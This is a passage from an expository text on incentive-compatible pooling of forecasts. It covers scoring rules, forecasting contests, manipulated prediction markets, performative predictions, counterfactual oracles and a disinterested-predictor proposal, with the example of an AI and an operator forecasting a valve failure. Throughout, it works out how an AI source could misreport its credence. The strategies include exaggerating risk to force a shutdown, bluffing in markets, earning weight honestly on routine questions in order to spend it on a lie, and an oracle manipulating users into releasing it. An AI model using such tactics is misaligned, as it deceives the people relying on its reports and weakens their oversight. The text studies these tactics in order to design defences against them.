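In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' model, the pooler multiplies a source's weight after each event by a factor $f(r,x)$, which depends on the report and the outcome. Each source wants to maximize its expected weight. Its current weight is already fixed, so it chooses the report with the highest expected $f$. A lone forecaster paid $f$ in money would face the same problem, so the update is truthful exactly when $f$ is a proper scoring rule.

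Suppose the factor is $1-\eta(r-x)^2$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how quickly weights change. With $\eta = 0.5$ and an honest report of 0.40, the AI's weight is multiplied by 0.82 if the valve fails and 0.92 if it holds, for an expected factor of 0.88. Reporting 0.50 instead would lower the expected factor to 0.875. Sources can't gain by colluding either, because a group's total expected weight is the sum of its members' expected weights, and honesty maximises each one.

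An update based on absolute error, $1-\eta\,|r-x|$, looks just as reasonable but fails badly. A source with a credence of 0.6 expects an error of

$$0.6\,(1-r)+0.4\,r = 0.6-0.2\,r,$$

which is smallest at $r=1$. The honest report has an expected error of 0.48 and a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.40. Any source with a credence above one half reports 1, and any source below one half reports 0. At the plant, the AI and the operator would both report 0, and the pooler would hear of a risk only when some source thought failure more likely than not. According to Roughgarden and Schrijvers, FiveThirtyEight's ratings at the time relied mainly on absolute error.

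With $\eta = 1$, the absolute-error factor is the probability that the source gave to what happened. Multiplying weights by that probability is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise confidence in competing models. A source that maximizes its expected weight still reports 0 or 1 under this rule. But a source that maximizes the expected *logarithm* of its weight reports honestly, because the logarithm of the factor is the logarithmic score. Whether a source is honest under this rule therefore depends on how willing it is to risk its influence.

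### What the pooler loses when sources are selfish

A truthful update must also produce good pooled forecasts. The usual benchmark is the best single source in hindsight, and a pooler with *vanishing regret* does almost as well as that source, on average, over a long run of events. If the pooler measures its loss by squared error, the standard update is already truthful and selfish sources cause no extra trouble. They do cause trouble when the pooler uses absolute error, which for yes-or-no calls is the number of wrong calls.

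| Pooler's forecast | Sources | Update based on | Long-run loss, as a multiple of the best source's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 or 1 | Honest | Absolute error | At most 2 |
| Always 0 or 1 | Want weight | Absolute error | Can reach 4 |
| Always 0 or 1 | Want weight | Spherical score | At most 3.41, and can reach 2.2 |
| Random choice of 0 or 1 | Honest | Absolute error | Approaches 1 |
| Random choice of 0 or 1 | Want weight | Quadratic score | At most 2.62 |

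The spherical score, another proper score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}$. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no truthful update brings the last figure down to 1, and neither does any untruthful one that meets mild technical conditions. The long version of *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* gives the intuition. A source that always reports one half has the same average absolute error as a source that is always certain but right only every other time. Every strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike gives the first source a better average score, so the weights stop tracking the error the pooler cares about.

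These are worst cases, for a sequence of events designed to cause trouble. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also simulated ten sources that switched at random between being well informed and badly informed. After 200,000 events, the pools with truthful updates had losses about 0.3% above the best source's. With the standard absolute-error update, and sources exaggerating in response, the pool's loss was still 14% above the best source's.

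### Shares of the total weight

A source's influence on a linear pool depends on its *share* of the total weight, so a source may care about the others' weights as well as its own. Roughgarden and Schrijvers left that case open. Suppose the AI and the operator start with equal weights, the operator honestly reports 0.10, and the pooler uses the quadratic update with $\eta=0.5$. If the AI wants to maximize its expected share after the update, its best report is about 0.42. A small gain in the AI's weight raises its share more when the operator has just lost weight, which happens if the valve fails, so the AI overstates the probability of failure.

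Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, solve this for a source that looks one round ahead. Their approach comes from wagering mechanisms, in which people stake money on their own forecasts and divide the pot by score. If source $i$ has share $\pi_i$ and earns the quadratic score $S_i$, its new share is

$$\pi_i\Bigl[1+\eta\Bigl(S_i-\sum_j \pi_j S_j\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

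The shares still add up to 1, and each source's new share rises linearly with its own score, so a proper score gives the source a reason to report honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) points out that the more familiar updates lack this linearity. With $\eta = 0.5$ and honest reports, the AI's share goes from 0.50 to 0.56 if the valve fails and to 0.48 if it holds.

A source that cares about its share over many future rounds is harder to keep honest. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, keep such sources nearly honest with *multiplicative weights*, where each source's share is proportional to $e^{\eta \times \text{total score}}$. They prove that any report more than $4\eta$ from the source's credence is worse than some other report, whatever the other sources do. With $\eta = 0.0025$, no sensible source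 strays from its credence by more than 0.01, and the pooler still has vanishing regret measured against the sources' actual beliefs. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) aims to remove the remaining gap for sources that treat events as independent.

These guarantees cover only sources that want influence for its own sake, not sources that want to use it on a particular decision.

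### Prizes for the best forecaster

A pooler can also give all the influence to the most accurate source instead of dividing it. A plant that tries out several suppliers' monitoring systems and keeps the most accurate one is in effect running a forecasting competition. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how the prize distorts reports. Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 0.8 and 0.9. The first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a chance of 0.2. If it instead reports anything above 0.9, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks has a chance of 0.8.

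In the valve case, the prize discourages the AI from raising the alarm. If both sources report honestly, the AI wins only if the valve fails, which it thinks has a 0.40 chance of happening. If it instead reports 0.09, just below the operator's figure, it wins whenever the valve holds, which it thinks has a 0.60 chance of happening. The AI therefore does best by reporting a lower risk than the operator does, even though it believes the risk is four times the operator's estimate.

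Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He explained afterwards that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can give every forecaster a strict incentive to report honestly. With a fixed number of events, a forecaster can win on only finitely many sets of outcomes but can make infinitely many reports. So at least two reports win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of them loses nothing by stating the other.

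They therefore use a lottery. With $n$ forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(S_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}S_j\right).$$

The forecaster can't control the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score. With the operator at 0.10, an honest AI expects to win with probability 0.545, and an AI that reports 0.09 expects 0.497. For a series of events, Witkowski and colleagues run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent and forecasters believe they are, this keeps forecasters honest, and the chance that the most accurate one wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

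Because the lottery only adds and subtracts scores, honesty is best even when forecasters would learn from each other's reports. Witkowski and colleagues analyse an older mechanism without this property, in which some forecasters' reports set the scale of the others' scores. If a forecaster treats the other reports as fixed numbers, honesty is still best. But suppose four forecasters each have their own imperfect evidence. High reports from the others raise the scale, and they are more likely when the event is going to happen. A forecaster with a credence of 0.8 then expects a scale of 0.6 if the event happens and about 0.45 if it doesn't, so it gives the first case extra weight and reports 0.843.

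The lottery's main drawback is that it needs a lot of evidence. Suppose the pooler wants to be 95% sure of choosing, from 100 forecasters, one whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best. According to the formulas in Frongillo and colleagues' paper, about 440,000 events are enough for the lottery and 170,000 for multiplicative weights. If everyone were honest, 1,500 would be enough for picking the highest score. These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests may need far fewer events. Still, the 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events, and a weekly forecast for one valve produces 52 events a year.

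A single human judge may be no better than a formula at deciding how much influence each source gets. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) constructs an equilibrium in which experts report their first impression honestly and then repeat it whatever they learn later, because revising the report would hurt their reputation more than a small payment for accuracy could offset.

### Markets as pools weighted by wealth

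A betting market applies the same idea with money in place of weight. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if the valve fails and sells for a price $p$. A bettor with credence $q$ can choose to have wealth multiplied by $a$ if the valve fails and by $b$ if it holds, as long as $pa+(1-p)b=1$. A bettor who wants to maximise expected log wealth, $q\ln a+(1-q)\ln b$, chooses

$$a=\frac{q}{p},\qquad b=\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

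One bettor's winnings are another's losses, so total wealth stays the same. If the bettors have wealth $W_i$ and credences $q_i$, this means $\sum W_iq_i/p=\sum W_i$, and so

$$p=\frac{\sum_i W_iq_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

The price is a linear pool of credences with wealth as the weights, and each bettor's wealth changes by Bayes' rule.

If the AI and the operator have \$100 each, the price is 0.25. If the valve fails, the AI ends up with \$160 and the operator with \$40. If it holds, they end up with \$80 and \$120. With the same credences the following week, the price would be 0.34 after a failure and 0.22 otherwise. If the true chance of failure is 0.40, the AI's log wealth should rise by 0.054 on average in the first week, and the operator's should fall by 0.257. These amounts change as the price moves, but the AI's expected gain in log wealth relative to the operator stays at about 0.31 a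 week. After ten weeks, the AI would typically be about 22 times as rich as the operator, and the price would be close to 0.40. Bettors with accurate credences gain influence without anyone having to identify them.

This derivation assumes that each bettor takes the price as given, which is false when there are only two. A bettor who knows that buying pushes the price up will buy less, so the price will reflect less of what that bettor knows. The result also depends on the bettors' attitudes to risk. A bettor who wants to maximise expected wealth bets everything on whichever side they think is underpriced, just as a source that wants to maximise its expected weight reports 0 or 1.

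### Trading once and trading again

When there are few traders, the pooler can take the other side of every trade. Hanson's market scoring rule, which pays each trader the new score minus the old one, works in this way. A trader with credence $q$ who moves the probability from $a$ to $b$ expects to earn

$$s\bigl[(a-q)^2-(b-q)^2\bigr].$$

The starting point $a$ was set before the trader arrived, so the trader does best by choosing $b=q$. The scores in between cancel out, so the pooler pays in total the last score minus the first, which is at most $s$ however many people trade.

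A trader who plans to come back can choose the probability from which its later trade starts. Suppose the probability stands at 0.25 and the AI's credence is 0.40. If it moves the probability to 0.40 and stops, it expects $0.0225s$. It could instead move the probability down to 0.10, wait for the operator, and then move it up to 0.40.

| What the operator does after the AI's false move to 0.10 | AI's total expected gain |
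|---|---|
| Moves it to 0.20 | $-0.0275s$ |
| Leaves it at 0.10 | $0.0225s$ |
| Moves it to 0.05 | $0.055s$ |

If the operator does nothing, the AI breaks even on the bluff, because it wins back on the second trade what it lost on the first. The AI profits if the operator takes the low figure as evidence, adds reassuring evidence of their own, and moves the figure lower still, because the AI is then paid for correcting a mistake it caused. The bluff only works if the AI can trade again after the operator does, so a pooler can prevent it by allowing each source only one trade.

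Trading only once doesn't remove the incentive to misreport that comes from an outside stake, because the last trader sets the final probability alone. If an AI has a credence of 0.20 and the operator is at 0.10, the AI has to report 0.50 to bring the equal-weight linear pool to the shutdown threshold of 0.30, which lowers its expected score by $0.09s$. As the last trader in a market, it only has to report 0.30, which lowers its expected score by $0.01s$.

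### Do manipulated prices recover?

The usual defence of markets is that manipulation gives other traders a reason to correct it. If the AI pushes the probability from 0.10 to 0.30 without good reason, anyone who knows that 0.10 is right can expect to earn $0.04s$ by moving it back. Without the manipulation, that person would have had nothing to earn and perhaps no reason to inspect the valve. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea modelled this formally in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009), assuming that the other traders don't know which price the manipulator wants. The more uncertain they are about it, the more an informed trader can earn, so more traders pay for information and prices can become more accurate on average. In a laboratory experiment that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, traders with an incentive to distort the price did not make it less accurate,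 because the others adjusted the offers they would accept.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, argue that such laboratory markets are a poor guide because they typically have student traders, simple information and only a handful of markets. They ran a field experiment on Manifold, where users traded in a currency that they could at the time convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They traded to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group and to lower it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

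| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 7 days | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

After 60 days, more than half of the effect remained. Rasooly and Rozzi had excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency to move, about two dollars at the time. They later moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of \$15.72, in 110 markets where users could exchange their winnings for cash. The effect faded faster in those markets but was still visible on every day they measured, up to the sixth.

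Prices recovered more in busier markets. After a week, the effect had shrunk by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the rest. It had shrunk by 47% in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and by 23% in the others, though that difference was only marginally significant.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests why the recovery is incomplete. In a simulation of eleven traders with log utility and widely spread beliefs, a 5-point push to the price wore off by only about 40%, because the traders became unwilling to bet any more against it. The push wore off less if traders also treated the price as evidence, and not at all if they adopted the price as their own belief. A trader who sees an unexplained purchase can't tell whether the buyer knows something, so moving partway towards the new price may be sensible. This is a weakness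 in Hanson and Oprea's defence, which needs some traders to have good information of their own.

The experiment tested small pushes in fairly small markets, averaging 27 traders at the time of the bet, so it is weak evidence about million-dollar election markets. In an earlier study by the economist Colin Camerer, who placed and then cancelled large bets on racehorses, the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. But a market on one valve would have a few traders and no outside estimate, the conditions in which Rasooly and Rozzi's pushes lasted longest. They also made only one bet in each market, whereas a determined manipulator could keep betting.

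### Earning weight on easy questions and spending it on one that matters

Even with a truthful update and no bluffing, a source can build up influence honestly and then use it to mislead. Suppose the pooler uses Bayes' rule to update the weights, and the AI cares about the logarithm of its weight but also wants the plant to close. Its credence is 0.40 and it reports 0.80, its equilibrium report in the averaging game. Compared with honesty, the lie costs it

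$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2}\approx 0.38$$

in expected log weight, or roughly a third of its weight. If the AI only needs to reach the threshold against an honest operator, a report of 0.50 is enough and the cost is 0.02.

The AI can recover this loss on questions that nobody has a stake in. Suppose a routine sensor has a 10% chance of giving a faulty reading, and the AI knows this and reports it honestly, while the operator says 20%. On average, the AI gains about 0.037 in log weight relative to the operator. About ten such questions make up for the lie of 0.80, and an AI monitoring a whole plant might answer that many in an hour.

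A source that has built up a large share of the weight can also keep much of its influence after the outcome contradicts its lie. If the AI starts with half the weight, reports 0.80 and the valve holds, its share drops to 0.18, and it can no longer force a shutdown when the operator reports 0.10. But if it first answers about 60 routine questions, it can expect its share to rise to 0.90, and the same lie then leaves it with 0.67. The pooler could not have predicted the lie from the AI's record, because the record was accurate.

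A source with more weight can also get the result it wants with a less extreme false report. The table shows an AI that wants a shutdown but has a credence of only 0.05, while the operator reports 0.10.

| AI's share of the weight | Report needed for shutdown | Cost in expected log weight | AI's share afterwards if the valve holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
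| 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

So earned influence protects the pooler well against a source with a poor record but badly against one with an excellent record. The pooler needs the reverse if a capable AI has a stake that it has had no occasion to act on.

The pooler could give important questions more weight, for example by applying the update ten times when a shutdown is at issue. Every lie would then reduce a source's log weight by ten times as much. But an honest AI that reported 0.40 would see its share fall from 0.50 to under 0.02 if the valve held, which it thinks is the more likely outcome. A source that also values its influence on later decisions might well keep quiet about a 40% risk. The pooler could instead keep separate weights for each kind of question, so that accurate sensor forecasts would not give a source more influence over shutdowns. But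 serious decisions are rare, so the weights that matter most would depend on very few outcomes. A simpler safeguard is to cap each source's share. With a cap of 0.20, the AI could not close the plant if the operator reported 0.10, however good the AI's record, but the pooler would also lose most of the benefit of knowing which source is better.

The threat of losing weight deters a source only if it expects to be consulted again. A system that the plant will replace next month, or a consultant on a last assignment, has little to lose. The threat also depends on the pooler learning the outcome. If a shutdown prevents that, an AI that succeeds in forcing one keeps all of its weight.

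## Fourth response: score reports only where they could not affect the outcome

Payments and track records both depend on comparing a report with what happened. A report that leads to closing the plant or making a repair can hide or change the outcome, and even a source that cares only about its score can gain from either effect. The pooler can respond by scoring reports only on outcomes they could not have hidden or changed.

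### When a shutdown hides the outcome

Suppose nobody at the plant finds out about the valve after a shutdown, so the pooler can score the AI only in weeks when the plant runs. The operator reports 0.10, so the AI can close the plant by reporting 0.50 or more. Adding a constant to a proper score normally doesn't change the AI's incentives, but here it determines whether the AI reports too high or too low a probability.

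If the pooler pays the AI $s(1-(r-x)^2)$ when the plant runs and nothing when it closes, the AI has an incentive to keep the plant running. With a credence of 0.60, it reports just under 0.50 for an expected payment of about $0.75s$, because an honest report would close the plant and earn nothing. If the pooler instead charges the AI $s(r-x)^2$ when the plant runs and nothing when it closes, the AI has an incentive to close the plant. With a credence of 0.40, its expected loss is $0.24s$ if it reports honestly and zero if it reports 0.50.

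A payment of $0.75s$ for each closure would remove both incentives in this case. But the AI would then earn the same amount for any report from 0.50 to 1, so it would have no reason to report 0.60 instead of 0.95.

The problem also arises when a pooler chooses between two risky options. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. The expert does best by also claiming that wind can't make a profit. The company then invests in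 solar, which the expert thinks is the worse option, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score for correcting the solar forecast.

### Ignoring the pool now and then

Chen and colleagues credit Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with the proof that strict honesty is out of reach while the pooler always follows the forecast. The remedy is therefore to try every option with some known probability. If the plant runs with probability $\varphi$, the pooler pays the AI its score divided by $\varphi$ when the plant runs, and nothing otherwise. The AI's expected payment is

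$$\varphi\cdot\frac{1}{\varphi}\cdot s\,\bigl[1-q(1-q)-(r-q)^2\bigr].$$

The probability that the pooler takes the decision cancels, so the AI can't gain by changing it, and the honest report is best again. This is a *decision scoring rule*, a score that depends on that probability as well as on the forecast and the outcome.

The pooler could always run the plant when the pool is below 0.30 and close it with probability 0.95 otherwise. The plant then stays open after one alarm in twenty, and when it does, the pooler multiplies the AI's score by 20. For an AI with a credence of 0.40, forcing a closure then lowers its expected score by $0.01s$, the same amount as when the outcome was always known.

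This method requires the pooler to sometimes run a plant that it believes is dangerous. With the earlier figures of \$120,000 for a shutdown and \$400,000 for an accident, ignoring one alarm in twenty costs the plant an average of \$1,000 per alarm at a pool of 0.35. At a pool of 0.90, it costs \$12,000 per alarm, and few managers would run the plant at those odds to keep a forecaster honest. The pooler can make $\varphi$ smaller, but at one in a thousand it has to multiply the score by 1,000 to keep the expected score the same.

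Chen and colleagues point out that the pooler can choose $\varphi$ after seeing the final forecast, because the sources need to know only that $\varphi$ is above zero. The plant could therefore ignore 5% of alarms near the threshold and far fewer when the forecast is 0.90. But the sources lose their incentive to be accurate about severe risks unless they believe that the pooler would sometimes run the plant at 0.90.

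The multiplied payments also vary much more. For an AI with a credence of 0.60, the standard deviation of the payment rises from about $0.1s$ to $3.3s$. The honesty proof assumes that a payment twice as large is worth twice as much, which is less plausible for a human expert when most alarms pay nothing and a few pay a lot. A more general formula in the same paper divides only the part of the score that depends on the outcome. With that formula, the AI can receive $0.76s$ whenever the plant closes. When the plant ignores the alarm, the AI receives $2.36s$ if the valve fails and owes $1.64s$ if it holds. The standard deviation falls to about $0.44s$, but the source has to be able to pay what it owes.

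Where a bench test gives a reliable answer, the plant can close at every alarm, test the valve after one closure in twenty, and multiply the score by 20 for the closures it tests. The incentive depends only on the chance that somebody learns the outcome.

### Shares for an adviser whom the pooler always follows

Some poolers can't commit to ignoring advice. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies what a firm can still get its expert to reveal if it always follows the expert's recommendation. An ordinary quadratic score on the expert's prediction makes the expert recommend whichever project has the most predictable outcome. Recommending a project that is certain to fail earns the top score of 1, while recommending a good project with ten equally likely outcomes earns 0.1.

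The firm can provably give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best option and its expected value to the firm, but nothing else about the possible outcomes. Every rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. An expert who owns shares wants the project to succeed, and the number of shares they buy at each price reveals what they think a share is worth. The firm must not let experts bet against the project, since they would then gain from bad advice.

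A share of the losses works less well when reports are pooled. Suppose the AI bears 1% of the plant's losses, so a closure costs it \$1,200 and an accident \$4,000. With a credence of 0.40, it expects to lose \$1,600 if the plant runs, so it wants a closure. Its honest report would leave the pool at 0.25, too low for a closure, so it reports 0.50. The AI now shares the plant's interests and exaggerates because of them, like a source that the pooler pays for the accuracy of the pooled number. Shares make a lone adviser honest because the firm acts on that adviser's opinion without averaging it with anyone else's.

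### When a report changes the outcome

Now suppose the plant keeps running, but the maintenance crew works harder on the valve when the pooled probability is higher. The chance of failure is 0.40 if the crew does nothing and $0.4-0.3P$ if it responds to a pool of $P$. With the operator at 0.10 and equal weights, the chance of failure after the AI reports $r$ is

$$f(r) = 0.4-0.3\cdot\frac{r+0.10}{2} = 0.385-0.15\,r.$$

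The AI's credence therefore depends on its own report. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report a *fixed point* if it equals the credence the source has after making the report, and use this as their standard of honesty. Here the fixed point solves $r=0.385-0.15r$, which gives $r\approx0.335$.

The AI can earn a slightly higher score with a different report. Its expected quadratic score is

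$$s\,\bigl[1-f(1-f)-(r-f)^2\bigr],$$

where $f$ stands for $f(r)$. The last term still rewards a report that matches the chance of failure. But the middle term, which measures how uncertain the outcome is, now depends on the report as well. The AI gains by making the outcome more predictable, which in this case means making a failure less likely. Its best report is about 0.354, which gets the crew to work a little harder and lowers the chance of failure to 0.332. The AI overstates the risk by 0.022 and gains only about $0.0005s$ by doing so.

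For any smooth proper score, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)},$$

where $G$ is Savage's convex function. The best report is therefore a fixed point only if the report has no influence at the margin ($f'=0$) or the score happens to be flat there ($G'=0$), which for the quadratic score is only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score misses the fixed point in some cases, even when there is only one. They also show that if the link between report and outcome is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point.

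For the quadratic score, the error is at most half the slope of $f$, or 0.075 at the plant. The slope is proportional to the AI's weight, so a weight of 0.1 would limit the error to 0.015. Pooling many sources with small weights therefore keeps the error small. The error can be larger when one forecast has a lot of influence. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, in which the report largely determined the outcome probabilities. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

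### Two outcomes and more than two

The pooler can also use the formula to reduce the error. If $G(r)=e^{Kr}$, then $G'/G''=1/K$ everywhere, so the pooler can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a large enough $K$. At the plant, $K=15$ reduces the error to 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential scores to prove that, with two outcomes and a known limit on the report's influence, the pooler can bring the source's best report as close as it likes to the truth.

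Such a score is hard to use because it penalizes errors very unevenly. With $K=15$, the penalty for a small lie is about 160,000 times as large at probabilities near 0.9 as near 0.1. An AI trained on this score would learn to be accurate about likely failures and might learn little about rare ones, which matter most for a valve. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with a similar guarantee is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

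With three or more outcomes, such as a valve that can stick open, stick shut or work normally, no score gives this guarantee. For small amounts of influence, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence. A rough geometric argument shows why. A score for three outcomes corresponds to a convex surface over a triangle of possible reports, and a small error requires the surface's slope to be small compared with its curvature in every direction. Every contour line of the surface would then bend so sharply that it closed into a small loop around a lowest point. Each part of the triangle would need a lowest point nearby, but a convex surface has only one.

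An accurate report may still be a bad one if there are several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The quadratic scoring rule gives 10% and 90% the same expected score, and 60% a lower one, so the AI has no incentive to choose 10% over 90%, even though a run would then be much less likely.

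Training can avoid giving the AI such a preference. At each step, the developer treats the current chance of failure as given, moves the report to match it, and then recalculates the chance. The AI therefore never gets credit for changing the outcome. At the plant, the reports go from 0.40 to 0.325, 0.336 and then 0.335, the fixed point. But the starting point determines which fixed point the reports reach. In the bank example, a first prediction just below 60% falls to 10%, and one just above rises to 90%.

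### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The pooler can also cut the link between report and outcome completely. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed such a scheme for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is extremely capable and that some possible answer would trick its users into releasing it. An ordinary reward for accuracy wouldn't stop the oracle from giving that answer if release brought a higher reward.

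A *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads before the outcome is known. On a small, randomly chosen share of occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. On all other occasions, it gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. The oracle therefore cannot increase its reward by manipulating readers, and it does best by reporting what it would expect if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing that state.

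At the plant, the pooler could seal the AI's report in one week in twenty, act on the operator's report alone, and score the AI only in those weeks. In a sealed week, the maintenance crew responds to the operator's 0.10 and the chance of failure is 0.37, so the AI reports 0.37. In the other weeks, that report raises the pool to 0.235 and lowers the chance of failure to about 0.33. The AI then overstates the risk by about 0.04, nearly twice the error of an AI scored by the ordinary quadratic rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits rose with the published forecast. The network's error fell to zero for unpublished forecasts but not for published ones.

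The pooler may want this gap when the report is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of risk ought to be self-negating. From the 0.37, the crew learns how likely a failure is if nobody heeds the AI. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the system's planning model, so no real answer has to go unread.

A pooler with several AI sources has to seal all their reports in the same weeks. If the pooler sealed one AI's report and read another's, the first AI would be forecasting what happens after the crew has acted on the second AI's report.

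Sealing removes only the incentive that comes from the score. Suppose the AI also gains from a shutdown. It doesn't know which weeks are sealed, and a report of 0.50 closes the plant in the other nineteen. The lie lowers its score by $0.01s$ in a sealed week, which averages $0.0005s$ over all weeks. The pooler can raise that average to $0.01s$ by multiplying the sealed scores by 20, but a large enough stake still makes the lie worthwhile. Decision scoring rules have the same gap. Chen and colleagues assume that experts have no preference between the pooler's options, and Wüthrich and colleagues point out that the other work on these rules also leaves out outside stakes.

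### Training a source that never acquires a stake

A developer could instead try to build an AI that has no stake in the outcome. Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported the launch of LawZero, a nonprofit through which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to build such a system, called Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace unwanted goals in current systems to training that imitates people, who have their own goals, and that rewards answers for their effect on evaluators.

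The proposed predictor would learn from records that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains human statements instead of imitating them. It would be trained to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed set of data. Training would never reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of the effects of its released predictions.

When a forecast can change its own outcome, the predictor works out the chance of failure for each number that the plant might release. Separate, auditable code then picks a number that would match the chance of failure if released. In the valve case, that number is 0.335. In the bank example, the code could choose 10% for stated safety reasons, and the predictor would have no part in the choice.

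To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate danger consistently across many questions, or by a very large amount. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare among all those with a given training error, and that nothing in training would favour them if it includes no signal about consequences. Their theorem shows that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share. They give theoretical reasons for expecting this product to be small.

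The argument fits the valve case badly because an AI that raises one report from 0.40 to 0.50 needs neither many coordinated errors nor a very large one. The guarantee also covers only a single predictor. Groups of interacting predictors are left to future work, but a pool may contain several predictors.

The evidence that such training would work is still mostly theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments proposed to test them but gives no results. The network that predicted company profits learned to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecasts, but it was far too simple to show whether a capable system would avoid picking up other goals. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports critics' objections that the approach may be less solid in practice and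 may arrive too late to matter. Such training also would not help with the operator, whose job may depend on keeping the plant open.

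## Fifth response: let sources correct for the rule's known errors

Sealed reports, scores and medians are all meant to get honest numbers into the pool. That only helps if the pooling rule handles honest numbers well, and ordinary averages often don't. A source that only wants a good decision may see that the rule is about to produce a wrong probability and that a false report would fix it. The fifth response holds that such a source should report whatever number makes the pooled probability right, even if that number isn't its credence.

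### Two sources with independent evidence

Suppose the plant's valve comes from a batch in which half the valves fail, so the AI and the operator share a *prior* (their probability before seeing any evidence) of 0.5. The AI analyses the valve's vibration and reaches 0.80. The operator inspects the seal and also reaches 0.80. The two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the valve would fail would learn nothing about the seal from the vibration.

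Each piece of evidence has moved the odds from even to 4 to 1, multiplying them by four. Together they multiply the odds by 16, so the correct combined probability is 16/17, or about 0.94. The linear pool and the logarithmic pool both give 0.80, because each averages two equal reports.

Now suppose the AI learns the operator's figure. It revises its own credence to 16/17, or about 0.94, but assumes the operator hasn't heard from it and will report 0.80. Like a source paid for the pool's accuracy, it wants the pool to equal its credence. Under the linear pool it would need to report 1.08, so it reports 1 and the pool is 0.90. Under the logarithmic pool it needs to report odds of 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985, and the pool is exactly 16/17. But the operator may have learned the AI's figure too, and may reason in the same way.

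| Who corrects | Linear pool: reports | Result | Logarithmic pool: reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One source | 1 and 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.985 and 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Both sources | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.985 and 0.985 | 0.985 |

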